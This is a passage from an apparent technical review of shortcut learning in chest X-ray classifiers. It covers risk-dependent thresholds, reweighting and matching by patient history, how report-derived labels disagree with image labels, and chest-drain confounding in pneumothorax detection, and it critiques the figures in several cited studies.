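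### Why sensitivity goes the other way

The team tried two ways of choosing an operating point with 95% specificity. In one, each risk group has its own threshold. In the other, everyone has the same threshold, set to give 95% specificity over the whole test set.

| Finding | Risk quarter | Sensitivity, own threshold | Sensitivity, shared threshold | Specificity, shared threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
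| Edema | Lowest | 0.595 | 0.246 | 0.991 |
| Edema | Highest | 0.299 | 0.521 | 0.871 |
| Pleural effusion | Lowest | 0.651 | 0.391 | 0.984 |
| Pleural effusion | Highest | 0.442 | 0.690 | 0.869 |
| Cardiomegaly | Lowest | 0.293 | 0.047 | 0.993 |
| Cardiomegaly | Highest | 0.186 | 0.403 | 0.846 |

With separate thresholds for low-risk and high-risk patients, the model finds twice as large a share of edemas in the low-risk group. With a shared threshold, it finds twice as large a share in the high-risk group.

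The same model gives high-risk patients higher scores whether or not they have the finding. A threshold that exceeds the scores of 99% of edema-free patients in the lowest-risk quarter exceeds those of only 87% in the highest-risk quarter. At that threshold, the model detects a larger share of edema cases in the highest-risk quarter, but its false alarm rate among edema-free patients is also about fourteen times as high.

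Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, illustrate it by simulating a disease defined by a continuous quantity, like blood sugar in diabetes, that a test measures with some error. The test mostly misclassifies people whose true value is close to the cut-off. If the whole population's values rise and the cut-off stays the same, the disease becomes more common, sensitivity goes up and specificity goes down. In their simulation, sensitivity and specificity could each change by about 30 percentage points. The effect also occurs in practice. In a review they cite, about a third of 23 meta-analyses had a significant association between how common a disease was and how accurate the test appeared.

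The simulation also predicts that a positive result is stronger evidence in a low-risk group, and the edema results match. In the lowest-risk quarter, an alarm at the shared threshold is roughly 27 times as common among patients with edema as among those without (0.246 divided by 0.009). In the highest-risk quarter, it is about 4 times as common. The first ratio is imprecise because few low-risk patients have edema, but a doctor who applied one average ratio to everyone would overreact to alarms in the highest-risk quarter and underreact to those in the lowest.

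Wang and colleagues suggest that image models may be most useful for low-risk patients, by finding unexpected disease. This looks optimistic at the shared threshold, where the model misses 61% of the effusions, 75% of the edemas and 95% of the enlarged hearts in the lowest-risk quarter of patients. A separate threshold for low-risk patients would catch many of these cases, but the software would then need each patient's records to select the threshold. Most alarms would probably still be false, because so few low-risk patients have the finding.

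Another table in the paper's appendix gives overall sensitivities at 95% specificity that conflict with these figures. An overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the group sensitivities, so it must fall within their range. The table lists 0.638 for cardiomegaly, but the groups range from 0.047 to 0.403. For pneumothorax, it lists 0.213, which is lower than in any group. The group figures are safer to use because they are consistent with a separate breakdown by earlier mention, where the sensitivities for cardiomegaly are 0.336 and 0.198.

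### Scores after reweighting and matching

Risk still varies somewhat within each quarter. Reweighting and matching remove the link between pre-test probability and label across the whole test set, using the formulas derived in the previous section. The table gives the results for nine findings, with the word-count text classifier and the image model's score in the highest-risk quarter for comparison.

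| Finding | Text only | Image model, standard | Highest-risk quarter | Reweighted | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.734 | 0.923 | 0.876 | 0.894 | 0.852 |
| Support devices | 0.681 | 0.906 | 0.858 | 0.885 | 0.833 |
| Edema | 0.717 | 0.891 | 0.812 | 0.861 | 0.749 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.703 | 0.879 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.722 |
| Consolidation | 0.611 | 0.818 | 0.778 | 0.798 | 0.641 |
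| Cardiomegaly | 0.688 | 0.811 | 0.728 | 0.751 | 0.666 |
| Atelectasis | 0.623 | 0.801 | 0.738 | 0.775 | 0.695 |
| Lung lesion | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.695 | 0.720 | 0.598 |
| Pneumonia | 0.550 | 0.707 | 0.693 | 0.692 | 0.624 |

Matching lowers all thirteen AUROCs significantly, by 0.12 on average. Reweighting lowers them by 0.03 on average, and the drop is significant for six: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, edema, lung opacity, effusion and support devices. The matched results alone would suggest that history accounts for a large part of the model's apparent skill, but the reweighted results suggest that the part is modest.

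Some of this gap arises because the two methods evaluate models on different populations. Reweighting preserves the overall distribution of risk, while matching keeps only negatives whose risk is similar to that of the positives, which is higher on average. For pneumothorax, matching keeps about 700 of some 20,000 negatives and discards mainly low-risk patients with unremarkable chests, who are the easiest to distinguish from patients with a collapsed lung.

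The choice of healthy patients can greatly affect any test's measured accuracy. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example in the opposite direction. A test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% when researchers compare infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, but a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92% in the general population.

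Changing the ratio of positives to negatives does not by itself lower an AUROC. Badgeley and colleagues checked this by randomly cutting their test set down to equal numbers of each, without matching, and the AUROC went from 0.78 to 0.77.

But the mix of risk groups can't explain the whole gap, as the pneumonia results show most clearly. The image model's AUROC for pneumonia is between 0.69 and 0.71 in all three risk groups. If a test set's positives and negatives are spread across those groups in the same proportions, the model should therefore score about 0.70, whatever the proportions are. Reweighting gives 0.692, as expected, but matching gives 0.624. For consolidation, the matched score is 0.641, although the model scores at least 0.778 in every risk group.

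A likely cause is that many patients have several X-rays in one stay. Someone who spends two weeks in hospital may have ten. The summary of that stay hasn't been written yet, so all ten share the same earlier summaries and get the same pre-test probability. The matching algorithm only minimizes the total difference in probability between paired X-rays. A negative X-ray of the same patient, taken a few days before or after a positive one, is therefore a perfect match for it, with a difference of zero.

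If many of the pairs arose this way, the model had to tell a patient's bad days from better ones using films that show the same heart, the same scars and often the same tubes. That is much harder than telling apart two people with similar histories. Some of the "negatives" may also be positive, since a radiologist who writes only "no change" leaves the label blank.

This would also help explain why the fall tends to be larger for rare findings. When there are few positives, there are enough negatives from the same stays to match them. The fall is 0.07 for effusion, which is present in 23% of the images, but 0.18 for consolidation and 0.16 for pneumothorax, which are present in 4% and 3%. Fracture doesn't fit the pattern, because it is rarer still and its fall is only 0.08. Repeating the matching without pairs from the same patient would show whether this explanation is right.

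Until someone does that, the reweighted scores are the better guide to how much of the model's AUROC comes from the link between history and disease. They probably understate it, because reweighting can remove only the part of the link that the text classifier has learned, and the XGBoost results indicate that the summaries contain more. A patient's doctor would also know things that no old summary contains, such as today's symptoms. On the other hand, reweighting lowered the score of the previous section's invented disease-sign model by 0.05, even though that model used no shortcut, and only the cardiomegaly score falls by more than that here.

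In the appendix, all thirteen standard scores listed for ResNet-50 are identical to DenseNet-121's, down to the third decimal of the confidence intervals, so someone must have copied them over. The appendix seems to show much larger falls for ResNet-50, with effusion going from 0.923 to 0.798 after reweighting, but the real starting point was probably well below 0.923, since ResNet-50 scored between 0.75 and 0.86 for effusion in the three risk groups. The fall from the reweighted to the matched score (0.798 to 0.739) is still valid because it doesn't involve the copied column.

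The calibration figures for the matched sets are also easy to misread, because matching changes how common each finding is. The error for atelectasis rises from 0.017 to 0.245. But half of the images in a one-to-one matched set are positive, compared with 18% in the full data, so probabilities that were about right before are bound to be too low. For rare findings, the reported error is too small for one-to-one matching. An error of 0.155 for pneumothorax would require the model to give the matched images an average probability of at least 34%, for a finding present in 3% of images overall. Either the matched sets in that table were not one-to-one or the figures are wrong.

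The label counts contain a smaller error. The column for the proportion of positives divides positives by negatives, so it gives 0.299 for effusion when the true share is 0.230.

### Shortcuts or harder patients

In the preprint, Wang and colleagues wrote that much of the models' apparent ability may come from "correlates of context rather than direct diagnostic cues", which would mean the models are relying on a shortcut. In the published paper, they accept that high-risk cases may simply be harder, and in the abstract they state more firmly that such cases "present a fundamentally more difficult visual classification task". Developers could try to train a shortcut out of a model, but if the images themselves are ambiguous, a radiologist would struggle with them too, and a doctor might do better to order a CT scan.

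The decline in AUROC across risk groups fits the harder-cases reading better. If a network adds a fixed amount to its edema score whenever it detects signs of long-standing heart failure, and nearly everyone in the highest-risk quarter has those signs, the addition barely changes how those patients rank against each other or the AUROC within the quarter. Yet the edema AUROC is 0.09 lower there than in the lowest-risk quarter, so something else must be lowering it.

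If the scores in each group roughly follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the sensitivities and specificities imply that edema-free patients in the highest-risk quarter score about 1.2 standard deviations above those in the lowest. Among patients with edema, the difference is only about 0.7 standard deviations. The scores of patients with and without edema are therefore closer together in the highest-risk quarter, as they were in the invented disease-sign model.

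A shortcut could produce the same numbers, though. High-risk patients differ in how many pacemakers, wires and scars they have, and much of that variation is unrelated to whether they have edema today. A network that responds to these things would have noisier scores in this group, and so a lower AUROC. The previous section used two invented networks to show that scores, labels and risk groups are not enough to tell such a network from one that responds only to disease.

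The word "fundamentally" in the abstract is therefore stronger than the experiments can support. They show that DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 rank high-risk cases less accurately when scored against labels taken from reports. Showing that the cases are harder to see would require giving the same images to radiologists without the history and finding the same decline. The labels might also be less reliable for these patients, because the radiologists who wrote the reports knew the history, and that would lower the AUROC even for a perfect reader of images.

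The preprint's wording is too strong in the other direction, at least for the findings that the model detects best. For effusion, the AUROC is 0.876 among the patients whose records most strongly predict one, and 0.852 in the matched test. A network that only inferred history could not come close to these scores. The model stays above chance on all thirteen findings, whereas the hip-fracture model of Badgeley and colleagues fell to chance when they matched on hospital variables. The case is weaker for lung lesion, because the earlier records alone predict it as well as the image model does, and the image model scores only 0.598 on the matched set.

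These results come from one hospital system, where one group of doctors' habits shape both the discharge summaries and the X-ray reports. All the patients had been in hospital before, so the results may not apply to first-time patients, who make up much of an emergency department's work and have no old records for a model to duplicate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Their experiments also do not connect the drops in score to anything visible in the X-rays. If the network does infer heart failure from the image, it could be using a pacemaker, the outline of the heart or the angle of a bedside film, and comparing scores with old discharge summaries cannot identify which.

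## Labels taken from reports and labels taken from images

Wang and colleagues scored their networks against labels taken from reports by radiologists who knew some of the patient's history. The history can therefore affect the label as well as the image, and a network that infers the history from the image can score well partly because the radiologist knew it too. To avoid this, some researchers ask radiologists to label the image without the report or any information about the patient, and these labels often disagree with the ones taken from reports.

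### How a patient's history affects the label

Suppose a radiologist reports edema whenever they think it is more likely than not. Two patients have the same faint haze in their lungs, which is three times as common in people with edema as in people without it. One has a history of heart failure that implies a 40% chance of edema, or odds of 2 to 3. The haze raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, so the radiologist reports edema. The other patient's history implies a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. The haze raises those odds only to 1 to 3, or 25%, so the radiologist doesn't report it.

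Both decisions are reasonable. But if the patient with heart failure also has a pacemaker, a network can use the pacemaker to predict which of two equally hazy films is labeled positive.

In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) compared report labels with image labels for 500 studies from Stanford's CheXpert collection. Five radiologists had labelled the images without seeing the reports or the patients' records, and another had labelled the reports' impressions without seeing the images. One impression mentions "decreased pulmonary edema", a comparison with an earlier film. The report label is positive for edema, but most of the image readers saw none. The labels disagreed in this way on edema in 49 of the 500 studies and on pleural effusion in 65. When they disagree this way on edema, a network that raises its edema score because of a pacemaker performs better if it is tested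 against the report label and worse if it is tested against the image label.

A network can also lose points for a correct answer when the report label is wrong. In 101 studies, the image readers saw an enlarged heart but the report label was negative. One of these was an X-ray from intensive care, where radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed.

Some disagreements come from the labelling instructions rather than from history. The radiologist labelling the reports was told to mark only the most specific finding, and so left "lung opacity" blank for a report of edema, while the image readers marked both.

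*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019) compared the labels of radiologists who read 1,000 images with those of another group who read the matching reports. The image readers marked a medical device or foreign body in 186 studies, and the report readers in 81. The image readers also marked an enlarged heart more often (121 studies against 37), but they marked consolidation less often (143 against 257). After reviewing selected cases, the team attributed most of the disagreement to radiologists leaving findings that needed no action out of their reports. More recently, Rafferty and colleagues asked two radiologists to check a sample of the public labels in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and the radiologists disagreed with many of them.

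The reason for the examination, which radiologists read before the image, predicts report labels fairly well. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, tested this on five findings in ReXGradient-160K, another public collection. Averaged over the findings, the AUROC was 0.749 from the reason for the examination alone, 0.643 from one image and 0.694 from two. The text rarely stated the answer, with only seven mentions of edema or effusion in the 1,349 test studies.

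The image model was weak, however, because the team used a network trained on ordinary photographs and never adjusted it to X-rays. Wang's DenseNet-121 scored between 0.80 and 0.92 on the same five findings in MIMIC-CXR, so the experiment doesn't show that a sentence from the referring doctor beats a good image model. It also doesn't show why the sentence predicts the label. Patients sent for breathlessness do have more edema, but the radiologist also reads the word "breathlessness" before deciding what to report. Predicting image-only labels from the same sentences would help separate these effects, but Shahid and Iqbal had only report labels.

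### Agreement between image and report labels

Fytas and colleagues collected both kinds of label for 650 studies from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled each frontal image as negative, uncertain or positive for each finding, without the report or the patient's history, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labelled the reports without viewing the images.

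The team did the same for 735 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, labelling the findings and impression sections of each report separately. Nobody settled the image readers' disagreements this time, so the team counted a finding as positive if either reader marked it.

Two people who both answer "no" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

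Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

For atelectasis in the Cambridge data, the final image labels are positive in 165 studies and one consultant's report labels are positive in 58. Both are positive in 42. If uncertain labels count as negative, the two sets of labels match in 511 of the 650 studies, or 78.6%. Chance alone would give 70.2% agreement, so kappa is (0.786 − 0.702) / (1 − 0.702), or 0.28. Fytas and colleagues mainly use a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement between "positive" and "uncertain" counts a quarter as much as one between "positive" and "negative". With those weights, kappa is 0.23.

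The table gives their weighted kappas for the four findings they analysed in most detail. The Cambridge comparison of image and report uses the same consultant's report labels.

| Comparison | Atelectasis | Consolidation | Lung opacity | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, two image readers | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Cambridge, two report readers | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
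| Cambridge, image and report | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| MIMIC-CXR, two image readers | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| MIMIC-CXR, image and findings section | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| MIMIC-CXR, image and impression | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| MIMIC-CXR, findings section and impression | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Image and report labels agree best on effusion, which is easy to recognise without the patient's history. On MIMIC-CXR, they agree on consolidation barely more often than they would by chance.

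Even the findings and impression sections of the same report often give different labels. Their average kappa is 0.31 in the paper's text, though the four values in its appendix average 0.34. For effusion, the findings section agrees better with the image labels (0.45) than with the impression (0.33). The disagreement matters because the software that labels MIMIC-CXR reads only the impression when there is one.

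### What the disagreements are about

Of the 165 Cambridge studies with a positive image label for atelectasis, 123 had no positive label from the report. Nearly all of those 123 reports don't mention atelectasis, since the consultant found only two in the whole collection that ruled it out. It is unclear whether the reporting radiologists missed anything, because one image reader marked atelectasis in 44 studies and the other in 165. The final counts of negative, uncertain and positive labels match the second reader's exactly, so the senior radiologist seems to have sided with that reader throughout. Many of the apparent omissions may come from that reader's low threshold for calling atelectasis.

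The consolidation labels are better evidence of a systematic difference. Of 148 studies labeled positive for consolidation from the report, 93 were not labeled positive from the image. The two consultants almost always agreed on whether a report described consolidation (0.94) and agreed moderately on the images (0.47), but agreement between image and report labels was only 0.22. The senior radiologist explained that consolidation is a more specific term than lung opacity, and that radiologists often use a patient's history to choose between the two. Someone who sees only the image may reasonably choose "opacity".

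The number of positive labels among the 735 MIMIC-CXR films shows how much depends on vocabulary:

| Finding | Image reader A | Image reader B | Findings section | Impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 176 | 209 | 182 | 161 |
| Consolidation | 181 | 40 | 37 | 44 |
| Lung opacity | 23 | 150 | 213 | 142 |
| Cardiomegaly | 27 | 9 | 188 | 101 |
| Edema | 7 | 3 | 106 | 102 |
| Pneumonia | 5 | 0 | 36 | 54 |

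Reader A marked many consolidations and few opacities, while reader B did the reverse. They may well have seen the same white patches but labeled them differently. A network that detects every patch would still lose points if it were scored against one reader's labels but used the other's.

Edema and pneumonia are a bigger concern. The Boston radiologists reported edema in more than a hundred of these studies, but the image readers were confident of it in only seven and three, and marked another 23 and 85 as uncertain. The edema scores of Wang's image and text models therefore measure agreement with a diagnosis that these readers rarely made with confidence from the image alone.

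The gap may have causes other than history. The image readers saw one frontal film, while the reporting radiologist often also had a side view and earlier films. All the annotators came from one British institution, and Fytas and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' habits may not be universal. The team's main comparison of models leaves out edema, pneumonia and cardiomegaly, so it doesn't show how the largest gaps affect scores.

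### Effects on scores and rankings

For the four findings that Fytas and colleagues tested, networks trained on report labels did better against image labels than against report labels. They should have done worse if their success depended mostly on patient history that only the reporting radiologist knew.

They fine-tuned ten vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, on report labels from MIMIC-CXR. For effusion, the models had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 against the image labels but 0.82 to 0.85 against labels from the findings section. For consolidation, the ranges were 0.79 to 0.82 and 0.69 to 0.74, respectively. Scores for atelectasis and lung opacity were also higher against the image labels. In Cambridge, the average AUROC for consolidation over 34 models was 0.77 on image labels and 0.71 on report labels. For atelectasis, the averages were about the same or slightly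 higher on report labels.

This is good evidence that the models detect something radiologists can see, at least for effusion and consolidation. The size of the difference is harder to interpret. The team left uncertain cases out of the scoring, and the image readers were uncertain more often, so the image test sets may contain fewer borderline films. The report labels also count a finding as absent when the radiologist didn't mention it, which penalises a model for detecting something the radiologist saw but had no reason to write down.

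The choice of label can also change which model comes out on top. For atelectasis in Cambridge, a fine-tuned version of the model GLoRIA ranked first against the report labels and ninth against the image labels. The leading model for consolidation on image labels fell to thirteenth on report labels. To compare whole rankings, the team used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

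Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across all 34 models, the correlation between image-based and report-based rankings was 0.96 for effusion and at least 0.80 for atelectasis. Among the ten fine-tuned vision-language models, it was about 0.21 for atelectasis.

That last figure is less serious than it sounds. Nine of those ten models had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.77 on the image labels, so small changes could reorder them. Similarly, image and report labels on MIMIC-CXR agree better on effusion than on the other three findings, yet the fine-tuned models' rankings on image labels and on labels from the findings section correlate at only 0.36, because their scores on the image labels are within 0.02 of each other. Changing the labels can therefore reorder models with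 similar scores on a leaderboard, but these results give little reason to think it would make a poor model look excellent.

### Whether image labels are a better standard

Image labels are not a gold standard either. In the Cambridge data, the two image readers agreed with each other less on atelectasis (0.15) than the final image labels agreed with the reports (0.23).

Other studies have also found limited agreement between readers. In *Standardized Interpretation of Chest Radiographs in Cases of Pediatric Pneumonia*, readers who had passed a standardisation test had a kappa of 0.50 for whether children had any consolidation. A more senior panel that arbitrated disputed films reached 0.61. *Deep learning, computer-aided radiography reading for tuberculosis* reports a kappa of 0.31 for consolidation between two radiologists in India, though they read only 60 films.

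Image readers also lack clinical information that a doctor would normally use, though the effect on accuracy may be small. *Radiology reporting*, a review of how radiologists write reports, describes a 1997 experiment in which five radiologists read the same X-rays twice, five months apart. Their average accuracy was 77% without clinical information and 80% with it. Clinical information can also mislead radiologists. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* cites a review by Loy and Irwig, which found several papers suggesting that it can draw a radiologist's attention towards the diagnosis the referring doctor already suspects.

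Fytas and colleagues conclude that neither kind of label is better in general. Image labels suit tests of what someone can see on the film, while report labels suit tests of agreement with the diagnosis a radiologist makes knowing the patient's history. The errors in the two kinds of label also have different effects. When image readers disagree more or less at random, every model's score falls and real skill becomes harder to detect. When the reporting radiologist's knowledge of the history affects the label, a model that infers the history can score higher without detecting the disease. A noisy image label is therefore usually safer for finding shortcuts, provided the readers agree reasonably well, as they do on effusion.

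Even if image labels were perfect, a patient's history would still be linked to the disease itself. A study would still need to match or reweight by history, and it could combine either method with image labels.

Some recent benchmarks use different kinds of labels for training and testing. The *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a public competition, takes its training labels from reports and its development and test labels from radiologists' annotations. Learning the habits of report writers should raise a model's score less on such a test than on one with labels from reports.

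Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) describe a Radiological Society of North America benchmark in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*. They used language models to extract labels from reports, then showed the labels with the images to chest radiologists, three per study. In 619 of 1,000 studies, at least two of the three radiologists did not fully agree with the labels. Some of those disagreements were minor, and others may have come from mistakes by the language models. The team chose the benchmark's 200 studies from the other 381. This makes the labels more trustworthy but leaves out the cases where image and report are most likely to conflict, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles those cases.

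## Comparing scores with and without chest drains and other signs of care

Matching and reweighting by medical history can lower a classifier's score without showing what in the image the classifier was using. Other researchers start with one visible sign of care, such as a chest drain, and label the test X-rays for it. They then compare the classifier's scores on patients with and without it.

Researchers usually make this comparison with chest drains, which are tubes that doctors insert between the ribs to let out the air of a pneumothorax. Because a drain is a treatment, it normally appears on an X-ray only after someone has diagnosed the pneumothorax. Networks can detect drains easily. *Review of Artificial Intelligence for Automated Assessment of Lines, Drains, and Airways* lists a network from the Charité hospital in Berlin that does so with an AUROC of 0.990. An untreated pneumothorax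 can kill, so an automatic alarm would matter most for patients who don't have a drain yet.

### Pneumothorax with and without a drain

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a reproduction of CheXNet trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewing the pneumothoraces the network had missed noticed that many of the patients had no chest drain. The team then labelled the test set for drains and found an AUROC of 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUROC was 0.87, close to the published figure for CheXNet.

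The share of alarms that were correct was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. Part of that difference is due to prevalence, because alarms are more often correct in a group with more true cases, and most of the pneumothoraces had a drain.

The team also grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features, without using the drain labels. In a cluster where the network made few errors, 84% of the patients had a drain, compared with 17% in a cluster where it made many. Drains, or something associated with them, therefore strongly affected how the network represented an image.

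The paper reports that 80% of the test pneumothoraces had a drain, which doesn't fit its other figures. If the team compared both groups with the same negatives, the overall AUROC must be the weighted average of the two group scores. That average is 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, but the reported overall AUROC is 0.87. A share of about 59% would fit. The gap between the groups doesn't depend on which figure is right.

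In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with other data. Two data science students labelled drains in Stanford's CheXpert collection until they had 300 pneumothorax images with a drain. The team trained DenseNet-121 networks on up to 24,000 CheXpert images and tested them on 300 pneumothorax images and 300 other X-rays, changing only whether the pneumothorax patients had drains. The AUROC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. On images from ChestX-ray14, it was 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without. More training data barely narrowed the gap on CheXpert, which was 0.10 with 4,000 images and 0.08 with 24,000.

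None of the X-rays without pneumothorax in this test had a drain. The score of 0.77 therefore comes from comparing only undrained patients, and drains cannot have contributed to it. It is well above chance, so the networks do detect something besides drains. It is also the more relevant figure for a doctor who wants to know whether an untreated patient has a pneumothorax. But the test leaves out patients who still have a drain in after their lung has re-expanded, and a drain shortcut would cause false alarms in these patients.

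### Vision-language models

Newer models learn from X-rays paired with reports. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six such models based on CLIP, which represents images and phrases as lists of numbers and learns to give matching pairs similar lists. To score pneumothorax without further training, they measured how close each X-ray's list was to the lists for "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings".

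They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), adjusted for how common the finding is:

adjusted AUPRC = 1 − log(AUPRC) / log(share of positives)

The adjusted score is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Five of the six models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher when the pneumothorax patients had drains. The exception was CXR-CLIP, although the paper's abstract states that all six did worse without drains. CXR-CLIP's AUROC for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, so the lack of a gap is not evidence that it is robust.

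In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at MedCLIP, which had the highest average score of the six models. They kept its image network fixed and trained a linear classifier on the output, using ChestX-ray14. The AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This gap of 0.03 is much smaller than the 0.17 that Oakden-Rayner's team found on the same collection, but the two numbers don't measure the same thing.

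### Why the gaps differ

An AUROC compares positives with negatives, so a drain study has to decide what to do with the negatives as well.

| Study | Test images | With drains | Without drains | Negatives used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | ChestX-ray14 | 0.94 | 0.77 | probably the same for both groups |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.77 | undrained only |
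| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | ChestX-ray14 | 0.81 | 0.66 | undrained only |
| Pedersen and colleagues | ChestX-ray14 | 0.84 | 0.81 | divided by drain, like the positives |

A network that adds a fixed amount to its pneumothorax score whenever it detects a drain does better when positives with drains are compared with negatives without them. If the negatives have drains too, the addition cancels out. A small gap in the MedCLIP test is therefore to be expected even from a model that depends heavily on drains.

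Comparing drained with undrained patients would expose the shortcut, but Pedersen and colleagues don't report those comparisons separately. Their overall AUROC of 0.839 and their patient counts imply that these comparisons average about 0.85. A model that ignores drains and scores 0.85 whichever patient has the drain would produce that average, but so would one that scores 0.95 when only the positive patient has a drain and 0.64 when only the negative patient does.

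Errors in the drain labels are another problem. Annotators labelled drains by hand only in the pneumothorax cases of ChestX-ray14. In the official test set, 63% of those cases have a drain. For the other X-rays, both Pedersen's team and Sourget's relied on a network trained on the hand labels, which marked 46% of the test X-rays without pneumothorax as showing a drain. That is hard to believe, because in a Munich collection labelled by hand, only 13% of the X-rays without pneumothorax showed one, even though the patients were X-rayed lying down and such patients tend to be sicker. The network may be mistaking other tubes for drains. It also misses some drains; when Pedersen's team inspected five images, they found drains in three that the network had labelled "no drain".

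Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but random errors of this kind mix the two groups and make any gap smaller. Other teams have had the same difficulty. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports a drain detector with 97.1% accuracy on hand-labelled images, but warns that its labels for other images may be wrong. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) deliberately trains networks on data where drains and pneumothorax go together. Its drain detector had an AUROC of only 0.84, and it used just the detector's most confident predictions.

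Drains can also produce a gap in scores between groups that seem unrelated to treatment, such as men and women. In ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, the share of patients with a drain differs by sex. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found a significant difference between the sexes in pneumothorax AUROC on CheXpert (p < 0.001), which was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data by drain (p > 0.1). A real difference may remain, but the result is a reason to check for drains before attributing a gap to sex.

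### Whether drained pneumothoraces are easier to see

A higher score on patients with chest drains than on those without doesn't prove that a network uses the drain. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal by itself and drain a large one. If the drained cases are larger, and so easier to see, a network that looks only at the lungs would also do better on them. Difficulty alone can produce a gap. In Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' paper, a hip-fracture network detected 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones.

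A chest drain lets the air out, so a drained pneumothorax may be small or gone by the time of the X-ray. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that some images in public collections were taken after treatment but are still labeled positive. If there is no air left to see, a network that gives such an image a high score is counted as correct but must be responding to something else.

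In *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*, Rueckel, Trappmann and other radiologists at LMU Munich labelled 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, recording both the drains and the greatest width of the air gap between lung and chest wall. Follow-up papers from the hospital use the same collection, so their results support each other less than results from separate hospitals would.

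Pneumothoraces with a chest drain were no larger than those without in the test set used in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021). The air gap was wider than 2 cm in 28% of one-sided cases with a drain and 32% of those without, and narrower than 1 cm in about 40% of both groups.

Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, give CheXNet's scores for each width. When the researchers compared drained pneumothoraces with undrained negatives, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on the width. The reverse comparison, of undrained pneumothoraces with drained negatives, gave much lower scores:

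| Width of air gap | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 0.593 | 0.542–0.644 |
| 1–2 cm | 0.483 | 0.418–0.548 |
| Over 2 cm | 0.550 | 0.495–0.605 |

CheXNet could not reliably rank a patient with an untreated air gap of more than 2 cm above a patient who had a drain and no pneumothorax. The size of the gap cannot explain this, because a network that looked only for air should find the widest gaps easiest to detect. Rueckel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the patients with drains and no visible pneumothorax may have had a little air left, but this would hardly make them look as abnormal as a patient whose lung is 2 cm from the chest wall. This result is the best evidence from any of the subgroup studies that a chest X-ray network relied on a drain, or on something that nearly always accompanies one, such as the after-effects of chest surgery.

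Rueckel and colleagues, some of whom worked for the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers, then tested networks trained to trace the edge of the collapsed lung as well as classify the image. For the final version, experts had checked outlines of the lung edge in all 3,993 positive training images. Its AUROC was 0.892 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.831 for those without. This gap of 0.06 was much smaller than the previous version's 0.17 (0.767 against 0.601). Each comparison used the same negatives. For air gaps wider than 1 cm, a drain in the positive patient no longer made a significant difference.

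The outlines may not explain all of the improvement. The previous version already had outlines for 47% of its positive images, yet its gap was as large as the one Oakden-Rayner's team had found. The final version also added new training images from several hospitals, including some from Munich that showed drains without pneumothorax. Such images train a network not to treat every drain as a sign of pneumothorax, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the outlines.

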